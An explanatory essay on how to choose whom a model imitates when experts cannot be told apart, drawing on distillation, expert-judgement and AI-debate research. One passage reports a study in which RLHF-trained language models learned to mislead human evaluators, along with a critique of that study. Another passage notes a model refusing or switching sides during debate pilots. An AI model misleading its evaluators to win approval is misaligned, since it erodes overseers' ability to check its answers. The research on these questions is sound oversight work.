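# Choosing whom to imitate when experts cannot be told from non-experts

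## The problem of choosing an exemplar

In imitation learning, developers train a machine-learning model (the student) to act like a chosen person or model (the exemplar). They use this method when they can find someone who does a task well but the developers cannot write down what doing it well involves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The person choosing the exemplar is often not an expert in the task, and the student will inherit the judgement of whichever exemplar they choose.

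Suppose a chemical plant wants a model that recommends, for each control-room alarm, whether to act at once, wait, or dismiss it. The plant could train the model on the decisions of its 50 operators. Ten of them are experts at triaging alarms, but the managers do not know which ten.

### From demonstrations to a trained student

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out as a short algorithm: collect demonstrations, define a model, and adjust the model until it matches them. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, fills in the steps. In the plant, engineers would log what the operator had on the screen at each alarm (the state, s) and what the operator then did (the action, a). They would pick a model f with adjustable parameters θ, which takes in a state and returns a probability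 for each possible action. Then they would look for the θ that makes the average mismatch with the log as small as possible:

average mismatch = (1/M) × the sum of ℓ(a, f(s, θ)) over all M logged pairs

The loss ℓ measures how far the model's output is from what the operator did. When there are only a few possible actions, ℓ is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the operator's action.

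Now suppose that an operator dismissed an alarm that called for a shutdown. A model that gives "dismiss" a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1 on that entry, while a model that favours the shutdown and gives "dismiss" only 10% has a loss of 2.3. Training therefore pushes the model towards the mistake, because the loss formula includes the operator's action but not what the alarm meant. Santana notes that behaviour cloning assumes the expert acts optimally, but the loss is calculated in the same way when that assumption is false.

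*Physical AI* notes that real recordings contain errors and differing operator styles, and that closely matching the demonstrations does not guarantee success at the task. A bad exemplar can be enough to make a student fail, but a student with a good exemplar can also fail, because its own small slips can carry it into situations that no demonstration covers. Engineers call this difficulty covariate shift.

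In distillation, the exemplar is a model. Engineers train a student that needs less computing power on the output probabilities or written answers of a capable model, the teacher, as *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) explains for language models. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) paired six teachers with five small students on a particle physics task, identifying the particle that a spray of debris came from. In all 30 pairings, the student became a better classifier than the same student trained without a teacher, and stronger teachers gave larger gains. The students also copied their teachers' mistakes, including mistakes that only their own teacher made.

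Some of those students ended up better than their teachers, which Agarwal and colleagues explain partly by the true labels used in training. They put a weight of 0.7 on matching the teacher and 0.3 on the true label of each example. A plant that had the correct decision for every logged alarm would hardly need an exemplar, but the choice still matters for a plant without such labels. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) describes training on teacher-written data as bounded by the teacher's capability, with a risk that the student also picks up the teacher's biases and fabrications.

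Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, measured how often students copied a single error by planting it in their teachers. They trained the teachers to end a list one item too early, which the teachers then did in 19–22% of their answers. Before training, the students made this mistake in at most one answer in 808. Ordinary training on the teachers' text raised the students' error rate by 19 to 23 percentage points, to about the teachers' level. In a newer method, the teacher grades text that the student has written. One of its two variants kept the error out over a short training run, but some students still acquired it when trained for longer.

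Not every error carries over in this way. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, distinguish noise from bias. A student that matches its teacher can do better than one trained on the raw data, because the teacher has already smoothed out random noise, but the teacher's systematic errors survive however much data the student sees. At the plant, one wrong key press on a night shift does little damage to the model, but an operator who has dismissed every low-flow alarm from one pump for years, believing the sensor is faulty, teaches the model to do the same.

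It is also unclear which quality the chooser should look for. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that a teacher's calibration often matters more than its raw accuracy. A teacher is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. An operator who is right slightly less often but knows when to be unsure may be the better one to imitate.

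### When a test teaches the chooser nothing

To pick among the operators, the chooser needs some procedure for drawing out what they judge or know. Such a procedure is an elicitation method. It could be an interview, a questionnaire, a forecasting exercise or, when the candidate is a language model, a prompt. The results help only if experts and non-experts tend to produce different ones, and Bayes' rule says by how much:

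posterior odds of expertise = prior odds × P(result given expert) / P(result given non-expert)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the test doesn't change the odds, and the chooser has learned nothing. An elicitation method is uninformative when the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible result.

In the plant, the prior odds are 10 to 40, or 1 to 4. Suppose the managers set a written test on alarm procedures and 90% of both groups pass. Then 9 experts and 36 non-experts remain, and the share of experts is still 20%, as it was among all 50. If only 60% of the non-experts pass, 24 of them remain beside the 9 experts, and the share rises to 27%. Experts now do better on the test than non-experts, but a randomly picked passer is still a non-expert nearly three times out of four. The table holds the experts' pass rate at 90% and varies the non-experts' rate.

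| Non-experts who pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Who remains | Share of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 9 experts, 36 non-experts | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 9 experts, 24 non-experts | 27% |
| 22.5% | 4 | 9 experts, 9 non-experts | 50% |
| 2.5% | 36 | 9 experts, 1 non-expert | 90% |

Each test result has its own ratio, so a test can be poor at finding experts but decent at excluding non-experts. With the 60% test, 17 operators fail, and only one of them is an expert. It is sensible to exclude those 17, but not to treat the other 33 as vetted.

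Repeating the test helps less than it would if each operator's results were independent. If they were, passing four versions of the 60% test would give a combined ratio of about 5, and experts would make up a little over half of those who passed all four. But whatever got a non-expert through the first version, such as a good memory for the manual, will probably get the same person through the rest. Repeating an uninformative test doesn't help at all, because the combined ratio remains 1.

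The managers also never see the table. They know only that 33 people passed, which is consistent with a test that 90% of experts and 60% of non-experts pass, or with one that 66% of both groups pass. To find out which test they have, they would need a group of people already known to be experts, and if they had that group, they could train the model on it.

The ten experts may still handle a real upset far better than their colleagues. "Cannot distinguish" describes a method as used by a particular chooser, and an expert reading the same interview transcripts might see the difference at once.

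### Goldman's layperson and the rich buyer

Philosophers asked how to recognise an expert long before anyone trained a model. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the question its modern form by asking whether laypeople, while remaining laypeople, can make justified judgements about which of two rival experts is more credible. He defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions, whether or not that person has a reputation for expertise. Scientists can evaluate a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, but laypeople either have no opinions in the field or do not trust their opinions enough to judge an expert by them.

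Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that may still be open to them:

- the arguments that the rivals offer for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other putative experts
- appraisals by people who assess expertise, which include formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the rivals' track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson has for identifying experts. To the objection that a layperson cannot tell whether an expert's answers are right, he replies that some answers can be checked later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things has shown some expertise, and observers need none of their own to recognize it. Often, though, laypeople cannot check the record. A juror,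 for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

Goldman applies the likelihood ratio to agreement. Suppose operator X classes an alarm as serious and operator Y concurs. Y's opinion adds evidence only if Y is more likely to concur with X when the alarm is serious than when it is not. If Y is equally likely to concur in both cases, Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X, and the second opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1. This holds even if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided the rate does not depend on whether the alarm is serious. So if thirty operators all picked up their habits uncritically from one shift supervisor, their unanimous opinion is no stronger evidence than the supervisor's alone.

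In *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann rejects simply asking the candidates whether they are experts, because false experts and overconfident people would also say they are. He argues that a layperson can often find out whether someone has more evidence than most people and uses trained methods of reasoning on it, but that it is much harder to establish whether the resulting judgements are reliable. The managers of the plant can see who took the training course and who checks the trend displays before acting, but they cannot see whose dismissals were right.

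Someone choosing an exemplar is in one respect worse off than Goldman's layperson, because the choice settles thousands of future questions at once, most of which nobody has thought to ask yet. The layperson wants to settle one particular question and can consult someone else about the next.

Money does not solve this problem. Suppose a billionaire wants a cure for cancer within five years. Somebody alive may know how to produce one with a billion dollars, but thousands of others claim to know, many of them sincerely, and a buyer who cannot tell them apart cannot direct the money to the right person. Offering more money attracts more experts and non-experts alike. If one in five applicants was an expert at the original fee, and doubling the fee drew 100 applicants, 20 of them experts, the share would be unchanged. Hiring a consultant to pick the experts raises the same problem, because someone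 must pick the consultant.

This argument is strongest where the buyer cannot check the product. Money works well for the many things that are easier to check than to make. The owner of a broken air conditioner, for example, can tell that the room is cool again without knowing any engineering. Buyers can also pay for trials and tests, though they then have to know a good test from a bad one. The regress of consultants does not have to go on forever. Goldman argues that once laypeople have verified a few experts by their track records, those experts can vouch for others. The whole chain then depends on finding some results that a non-expert can understand.

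### Why safety-critical tasks make it worse

Here, a task is safety-critical when failures are rare, harmful and often discovered late. Each of these features makes it harder to choose whom to imitate. Because failures are rare, most operators have a clean record whether or not they are good at triage. Because failures are harmful, the plant cannot test candidates on real emergencies. And when an operator wrongly dismisses an alarm, the damage may surface months later as a cracked pipe, and by then the model has already trained on that decision and others like it.

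Average scores can hide this problem. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* cites work by Lukasik and colleagues, who found that distillation can amplify errors on difficult classes of images even as it improves average accuracy. The alarms that precede a serious accident are likely to be among the difficult cases, and any log contains few of them. A student could therefore match its exemplar more closely on average each month while getting worse on those alarms.

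Imitation can also spread one person's mistakes. When 50 people share the work at a plant, one operator's bad habit affects only that operator's shifts, and a colleague may catch it. If the plant trains a model to imitate that operator and runs it around the clock, the habit affects every shift.

### Four answers

Researchers and practitioners have proposed four approaches. The first is to trust the candidates whom others in the field respect or who defend their judgements best. The second is to score candidates on questions with known answers, or to look at what happened after their past decisions. The third, for when no answers are available, is to look for possible signs of expertise in the judgements themselves, such as whether a candidate treats like cases alike. The fourth is to train the student on many demonstrators instead of one, and rely on the pooling method to limit the harm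 from weaker ones.

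## Choosing by reputation, credentials and argument

The managers at the plant could start by asking each operator whom they would most want on shift in an emergency. This takes little effort and gives answers the same day. Scoring operators on results would take longer, because the most dangerous alarms may not come up for years.

Colleagues also see things that the log leaves out, such as who looks at the trend display before dismissing an alarm, who calls for help early, and who clicks alarms away just to clear the screen. They can recognise a careless decision without knowing how it turned out. There is also general evidence for trusting people's standing. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) cites earlier research in which experts usually estimated facts in their own field better than laypeople did, and in which judgement improved with experience in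 physics and weather forecasting.

When two operators disagree, the managers can ask them to explain their reasoning to each other. A manager who could not have classified the alarm may still notice that one operator keeps dodging the other's main objection. Goldman lists such exchanges among the evidence laypeople can use, along with credentials and the agreement of other experts.

### Leong's proposal to imitate the wise

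Chris Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* applies this approach to wisdom, which is even harder to test than alarm triage. Leong suggests that an AI laboratory train models to imitate "people the lab considers to be wise". The laboratory would start with a model trained on internet text and fine-tune it (train it further on narrower material), moving from ordinary articles to philosophy essays and serious discussions, and then to data from all the people it had chosen. It would then make a separate version for each person, so that a user could consult several advisers and have them debate each other.

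Leong thinks training a model to imitate a chosen person is safer than training it to produce advice that people rate as wise, partly because imitation is easier to check. Developers can ask a living person whether they would say what the model said, whereas finding out whether a piece of advice was wise may take years. They can also ask that person to reconsider views that seem to conflict with each other. These checks make the model imitate the person more faithfully, but they don't show whether the person is wise.

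An obvious objection is that the laboratory would be picking its favourites. Leong accepts that the choice is subjective but replies that the alternative is too, because when developers train one model on many people's ratings, somebody still has to choose the raters, and that choice is harder to see. He adds that different projects could choose different people, and that the first people chosen could help the laboratory find others it had missed. He expects that many wise people would make similar recommendations, and that if the advisers debate one another well, a few poor choices will do little harm.

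These replies deal with favouritism better than with ignorance. Outsiders can object to a public list of names, which is an advantage over an anonymous pool of raters. But relying on the first people chosen to find others raises the same problem as hiring a consultant to pick the experts, and advisers who shared a mistaken outlook would also agree with one another. Leong calls his assessments "hot-takes" and says that the power of the method depends hugely on whom the laboratory can train on. His point about debate is more promising because the laboratory needn't have chosen well, provided that debate exposes bad advice even when the listener knows less than the speakers.

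### Recruiting by credentials

Someone with no opinion about who is wise can choose by licences and years of experience. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) chose experts this way in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, which tested whether language models could replace experts in grading answers about diet and mental health. They recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists by emailing university campuses, hospitals and local practices, and used a questionnaire to record each person's education, specialty, workplace and time in the profession. The dietitians averaged 9.6 years of experience and the psychologists 15.2.

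The researchers wrote 25 instructions for each field, and the experts and the model judges picked the better of two answers to each. The models agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that developers should keep human experts in the process. That is reasonable, but it relies on the experts' credentials. Nobody had independently established which answers were better, so when a model and a dietitian disagreed, the only reason to side with the dietitian was the dietitian's training.

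A licence is good evidence that someone knows more about nutrition than a passer-by, and anyone choosing among strangers should use it. It helps much less in ranking ten people who all hold one. The plant's problem is closer to this second case, since all 50 operators are presumably qualified for the job.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, went one step further. They chose people by background to judge the output of language models, then used known answers to check whether those backgrounds were a sign of skill. Through the freelance marketplace Upwork, they recruited 35 native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. To judge computer programs, they recruited ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew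 Python. They then trained everyone on warm-up examples and checked their skills by how often they made mistakes. The managers of the plant can easily choose people by background too, but they can test them only on alarms whose correct handling somebody has already established.

### Peer ratings and measured accuracy

Burgman and colleagues tested whether standing predicts accuracy. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, ecology and animal health. The participants ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications.

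At each workshop, the participants briefly described their training and experience. Each then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected that person to do on test questions about the workshop's topic. A person's status was measured as the average rating they received from the others. The participants then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the researchers knew, for example from experimental results not yet published. They saw one another's estimates, usually discussed the differences, and answered again.

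The questions had very different scales, so the researchers first put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

scaled answer = (answer − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here "lowest" and "highest" are the extremes among the group's answers and the true value. A person's error was then the average over all N questions of the gap between the scaled truth x and that person's scaled answer r:

error = (1/N) × the sum of |log₁₀((x + 1)/(r + 1))|

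A perfect score is 0, and the largest possible error on one question is about 0.3. Someone who answers at the top of the range when the truth is in the middle has an error of about 0.12. The logarithm prevents one wild guess from dominating a person's score.

The table gives the correlations, which run from −1 to 1. In the last two columns, a negative number supports reputation as a guide to accuracy, because it means that people with higher ratings made smaller errors.

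| Workshop | People in the accuracy comparison | Self-rating and peer rating | Peer rating and years of experience | Peer rating and publications | Peer rating and error, before discussion | Peer rating and error, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.85 | 0.51 | −0.12 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
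| Public health | 25 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.50 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.29 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Their views of their own expertise matched their colleagues' views, and both tended to rise with years of experience and, less consistently, with publications. But none of the twelve correlations between status and error was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that every group contained someone who was consistently fairly accurate, but that this person can be identified only by testing people, not by their status.

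That conclusion is a little stronger than the figures support. Nine of the twelve correlations between rating and error are negative, meaning that higher-rated people tended to make smaller errors, and groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to detect a modest relationship. Weighted by group size, the correlations average about −0.18 both before and after the discussion. If ratings and errors both followed bell curves, a correlation of that size would mean that the higher-rated of two randomly chosen people was the more accurate about 56% of the time. Reputation may well have been some guide to accuracy in these workshops, but choosing by it would have been only slightly better than tossing a coin.

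A defender of reputation could make two further objections. With only five to ten questions each, luck affects the accuracy scores and makes any real relationship look weaker. Colleagues also don't normally watch one another estimate quantities on paper, so an operator's workmates may know who stays calm and thorough in an upset without knowing who would do well in a quiz.

However, the ratings do not seem to have depended on watching anyone work. In two of the workshops, most participants had never met before and rated one another after introductions of about a minute, yet self-ratings and peer ratings agreed closely. The raters probably all relied on the same short introductions, so their agreement adds little evidence, as with the thirty operators who learned from one supervisor. Burgman and colleagues also report that the overall pattern was the same whether or not the participants knew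 one another.

Discussion helped much more than reputation did. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops after people had compared estimates and cross-examined one another. The group's average after discussion roughly matched or beat the estimates of its most respected member in every workshop except the one on risk analysis, where that member was slightly more accurate.

### Debate before a non-expert judge

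The people discussing frogs and weeds all knew something about the subject, but the plant's managers would be listening to arguments in a field they do not know. AI researchers have studied a similar situation. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question over several turns, and a judge who could not reliably answer the question alone picks the winner. The researchers hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend, because the opponent has an incentive to point out its flaws.

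Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one consultant, much as an employer might interview a single impressive candidate. Researchers have the consultant argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

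The most encouraging results come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Non-expert judges answered questions about a short story that only the debaters had read. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, and with the most persuasive debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% after a consultancy and 60% without help.

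*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots in which a team at New York University tested whether debate also works when the judge lacks a skill rather than access to a text. Five people with no programming experience saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the program would produce. They could question the models and use a search engine. In each pilot, they judged a total of ten debates and ten consultancies. The first pilot used fairly easy problems argued by GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder ones argued by Claude 3 Opus.

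The judges were right in eight of the ten debates in each pilot. With a single consultant, they were right in all ten cases in the first pilot and nine of ten in the second. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned a program that looks like the standard method for writing a number in base 3 but subtracts where that method divides. Given 8, it outputs 222 instead of 22.

Debate did slightly worse than its own baseline in both pilots, but with ten verdicts in each group, the difference was only two verdicts in the first and one in the second. The team stopped and wrote a postmortem because the consultants had been too easy to catch. On easy questions, the models argued badly for wrong answers, and Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused or switched sides. On harder questions, the models defending the right answer also made too many mistakes. One debater admitted that its own answer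 was implausible, and one consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5, which a judge could reject without knowing any programming. The team had wanted to study advisers who could exploit a large gap in expertise. Because it had no such advisers, it wrote in the postmortem that the pilots should not count as a negative result for debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the test that the New York team wanted. Its debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model, and they had no hidden text. The judges were people without expertise in the ten scientific and technical topics under debate. The researchers required each debater to stick to one coherent general position, to stop it from quietly conceding. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

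The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people. In the experiment where individual judges ruled on the same claim before and after reading a debate about it, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who heard a single consultant did not improve. The gain from debate is real and came against a competent opponent, but the judges had only two answers to choose from and still picked the wrong one more than 40% of the time.

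| Study | What the judges lacked | Without help or beforehand | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The text of a story | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, first pilot | Programming skill | Not measured | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, second pilot | Programming skill | Not measured | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
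| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the topic | 41.3% (debate group), 51.3% (consultancy group) | 57.6% | 48.8% |

The studies differ too much to be ranked from the table, but the hidden text probably explains much of the success in the first row. A debater can supply a missing fact by quoting the right sentence, but can't teach a judge to read a program in a few short speeches. In the story experiments, software checked whether quotations were genuine, so the judges did not have to take them on trust. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier work without such an information gap did not consistently find debate better than letting the judge answer without one. Prior knowledge matters as well. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease with 70.1% accuracy after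 a debate, but most adults had followed that topic for years.

A judge can learn from an adviser's arguments only if the adviser knows more than the judge and the judge knows enough to check them. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), stronger models proposed and criticised solutions to problems in code, logic and mathematics, and weaker models judged them. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge was capable enough to check the critic's points. Weaker judges only summarised the arguments, or made arithmetic mistakes when they tried to check them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games, including debate, in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

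Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. With one pair of models, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The questions on which critics fail are probably harder, which accounts for some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's view without checking it. Their critic was also free to agree with the proposer, and a commenter objected that this made the setup a grading aid rather than a debate. The results therefore apply more to getting an honest second opinion than to choosing between rivals who each want to win.

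Honesty is also the biggest difference between the experiments and choosing a person to imitate. The New York judges often caught a false answer because a model trained to be truthful defended it weakly. An operator who has dismissed one pump's alarms for years believes what he says. He will not contradict himself or switch sides, and he can give a plausible account of why the sensor is faulty. Presentation can also mislead judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that changing only how one side presented its case moved the verdicts of 369 participants by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

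### Training for approval

Picking the most convincing candidate improves accuracy only to the extent that more convincing candidates are also more accurate. Wen and colleagues studied an extreme case, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards whatever people approve of. People rate the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

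They tested it on questions about long stories and on programming problems. After the models were trained, recruits approved of their answers more often, by 6 and 9 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14 points in programming, although the answers were hardly more correct. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, false approvals rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in the two reading versions, and from 30% to 48% in programming. The recruits had not become careless, since they used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

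Later work has weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the stories used in training were cut so short that, in 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not have rewarded the model for being right. Since the model usually could not learn to be right either, it is unsurprising that it became more persuasive instead.

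The critics then reran one of the two reading versions with a newer model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in the original set-up. They did not rerun the other reading version or the programming task, or repeat the study with human judges. Wen and colleagues told them that the limits on information were deliberate, because real evaluators are often short of time and information too.

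The original experiment is now doubtful evidence about how ordinary RLHF affects a model. It is more relevant to a chooser who cannot check the answers, because the reward model could not check them either. Wen and colleagues also found that models they trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less. Together with the rerun, this suggests that the danger comes from rewarding approval when the person approving cannot check the answers, rather than from any use of human judgement.

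Picking the most convincing of 50 operators selects for convincingness much less strongly than thousands of rounds of training do. But if convincingness and accuracy were unrelated among the operators, the chosen operator would be no more accurate than average, and that operator's mistakes would be harder for the managers to spot.

### Conditions under which standing and argument help

Reputation is most useful when the people judging a colleague find out how that colleague's decisions turn out. Weather forecasters learn within days whether a colleague was right, so they can base their opinion on the record. Operators can do the same for frequent, minor alarms, because they notice when a colleague's dismissals keep leading to call-backs on the next shift. For the rare alarm that precedes a serious accident, they have little except a colleague's experience and manner to judge by, much like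 the strangers in Burgman's workshops.

Suppose that colleagues' ratings put an expert above a non-expert 56% of the time. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, the plant's ten highest-rated operators would include two or three experts, compared with an average of two among ten operators chosen at random. The ratings would cost the managers almost nothing, but they would still be more likely than not to train the model on a non-expert.

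Arguments are most useful when they point to something the listener can check. If an operator argues that the sensor must be at fault because the flow reading dropped while the pressure downstream held steady, the managers can look at the pressure trace. If the operator says only that the alarm "felt like a false one", they can only judge the operator's confidence. Debate also requires a rival who knows enough to raise the right objection. If all 50 operators learned from the same supervisor that low-flow alarms from that pump are harmless, a debate between any two of them will not change that belief.

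Winning an argument about one alarm is also weak evidence that an operator will judge other alarms well. Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over by questioning some judges on a neighbouring subtopic afterwards. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, a difference well within what chance could produce. Those judges had to carry over only one corrected belief, whereas managers who choose an operator because he won a debate are assuming that his judgement will be equally good on alarms nobody discussed.

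## Choosing by demonstrated outcomes

The managers could instead judge operators by their track records, which Goldman considered perhaps the best evidence available to laypeople. Suppose one operator's decisions keep turning out well, while colleagues responding to the same alarms cause needless shutdowns and miss real faults. The managers then have a reason to imitate that operator, even if he explains himself badly, because on this view an expert is someone who reliably does better.

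### Ericsson's criterion

Psychologists who study expertise had a similar problem when choosing research subjects. *Deliberate practice and acquisition of expert performance* recounts that Ericsson and Smith proposed studying reproducibly superior performance instead of people with a reputation for expertise. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) define expertise as knowledge of a particular field, gained through experience or training, that leads to "superior, reproducible performance" on tasks in that field. They insist on reproducibility because almost every outcome is partly luck, especially in small samples.

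They give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently about the stars but whose predictions have nothing to do with what happens. Anyone who judged by quality of argument might pick the astrologer. Judging by outcomes also helps good candidates who would do badly in an interview. As people practise a skill, steps they once took deliberately become automatic, and Larrick and Feiler note that experts' accounts of how they decide are often incomplete or even wrong.

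Long experience is not a substitute for demonstrated results. In *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice on the Development of Superior Expert Performance*, Ericsson (2006) writes that people need extensive experience to reach very high levels of performance, but that many experienced people never reach them. Larrick and Feiler cite early studies in which practising clinical psychologists were no better than psychology students at making psychological diagnoses.

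Choosing by demonstrated outcomes is easiest where everyone does the same task. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* points out that chess masters almost always beat recreational players in tournaments. But two operators rarely face the same alarm under the same conditions, so the managers would have to set up a comparison themselves.

### Cooke's classical model

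The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used method, the classical model, which scores experts on questions whose answers can be checked and gives more weight to those who do well. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and the spread of food-borne disease, where decision-makers need estimates that nobody can yet check.

The first step is to write the seed questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise analysts to take them from the same field as the real questions, ask them in the same format, and make sure the candidates can't already know the answers. Ideally the answers become available soon after the test. Suppose engineers at the plant will open ten valves for inspection next month. Each operator studies the flow readings and estimates what percentage of each valve is blocked.

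For each valve, the operator gives three figures: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it has a 50% chance of falling below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible values into four intervals. If the operator is well calibrated, the intervals should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values, from lowest to highest.

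After the inspection, the analyst works out the share s of true values that fell into each interval and compares it with the expected share p. With M seed questions, the mismatch is:

mismatch = 2M × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated operator would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means that the results fit the operator's stated probabilities, and a score near 0 means that they almost certainly don't.

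Calibration alone would favour cautious people who give very wide ranges, so the model also calculates an information score. The analyst first sets the range of possible answers, here 0 to 100%. Then r is the fraction of that range that an interval covers:

information = the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four intervals

Narrow ranges give a high information score whether or not they contain the truth. The model therefore multiplies the information score by the calibration score to get the operator's weight. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands while information scores change slowly, so the weight depends mostly on calibration.

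The last step is to set a cut-off, and candidates whose calibration scores fall below it get no weight. The analyst usually tries several cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the weighted average of the candidates' forecasts the highest product of calibration and information. According to Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, the cut-off is also part of the reason that, in the long run, candidates maximise their expected score only by stating what they really believe.

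The table shows the method applied to two operators, with a cut-off of 0.05. For simplicity, each operator's information score is the same on every valve.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the low figure | 1 | 2 |
| True values between low and middle | 4 | 3 |
| True values between middle and high | 4 | 2 |
| True values above the high figure | 1 | 3 |
| Mismatch | 0.89 | 10.6 |
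| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Typical answer (low, middle, high) | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.016 |
| Share of weight without a cut-off | 97% | 3% |
| Share of weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

Half of the true values fell outside Operator B's ranges, which should have contained 90% of them. B sounds more precise, so a manager who interviewed both operators might well have preferred B.

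Small differences between calibration scores mean much less. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that one got four middle figures exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the middle figure, which upset the expected balance between intervals. Hanea and Nane recommend treating any score above about 0.05 as good. Calibration scores are therefore better for finding badly calibrated people than for ranking the rest.

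According to Cooke, only 140 of the 530 experts in 49 studies carried out since 2006 scored above 0.05. Within a single study, the best expert's score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst expert's. Organisations had recruited these experts for their expertise. Even so, most panels contained only one or two who did well.

### Testing the weights on new questions

The classical model is useful only if people who do well on seed questions also do well on others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. On the seed questions, performance weights did better in 32 of the studies, but this is weak evidence because the method had chosen the weights to fit those same questions.

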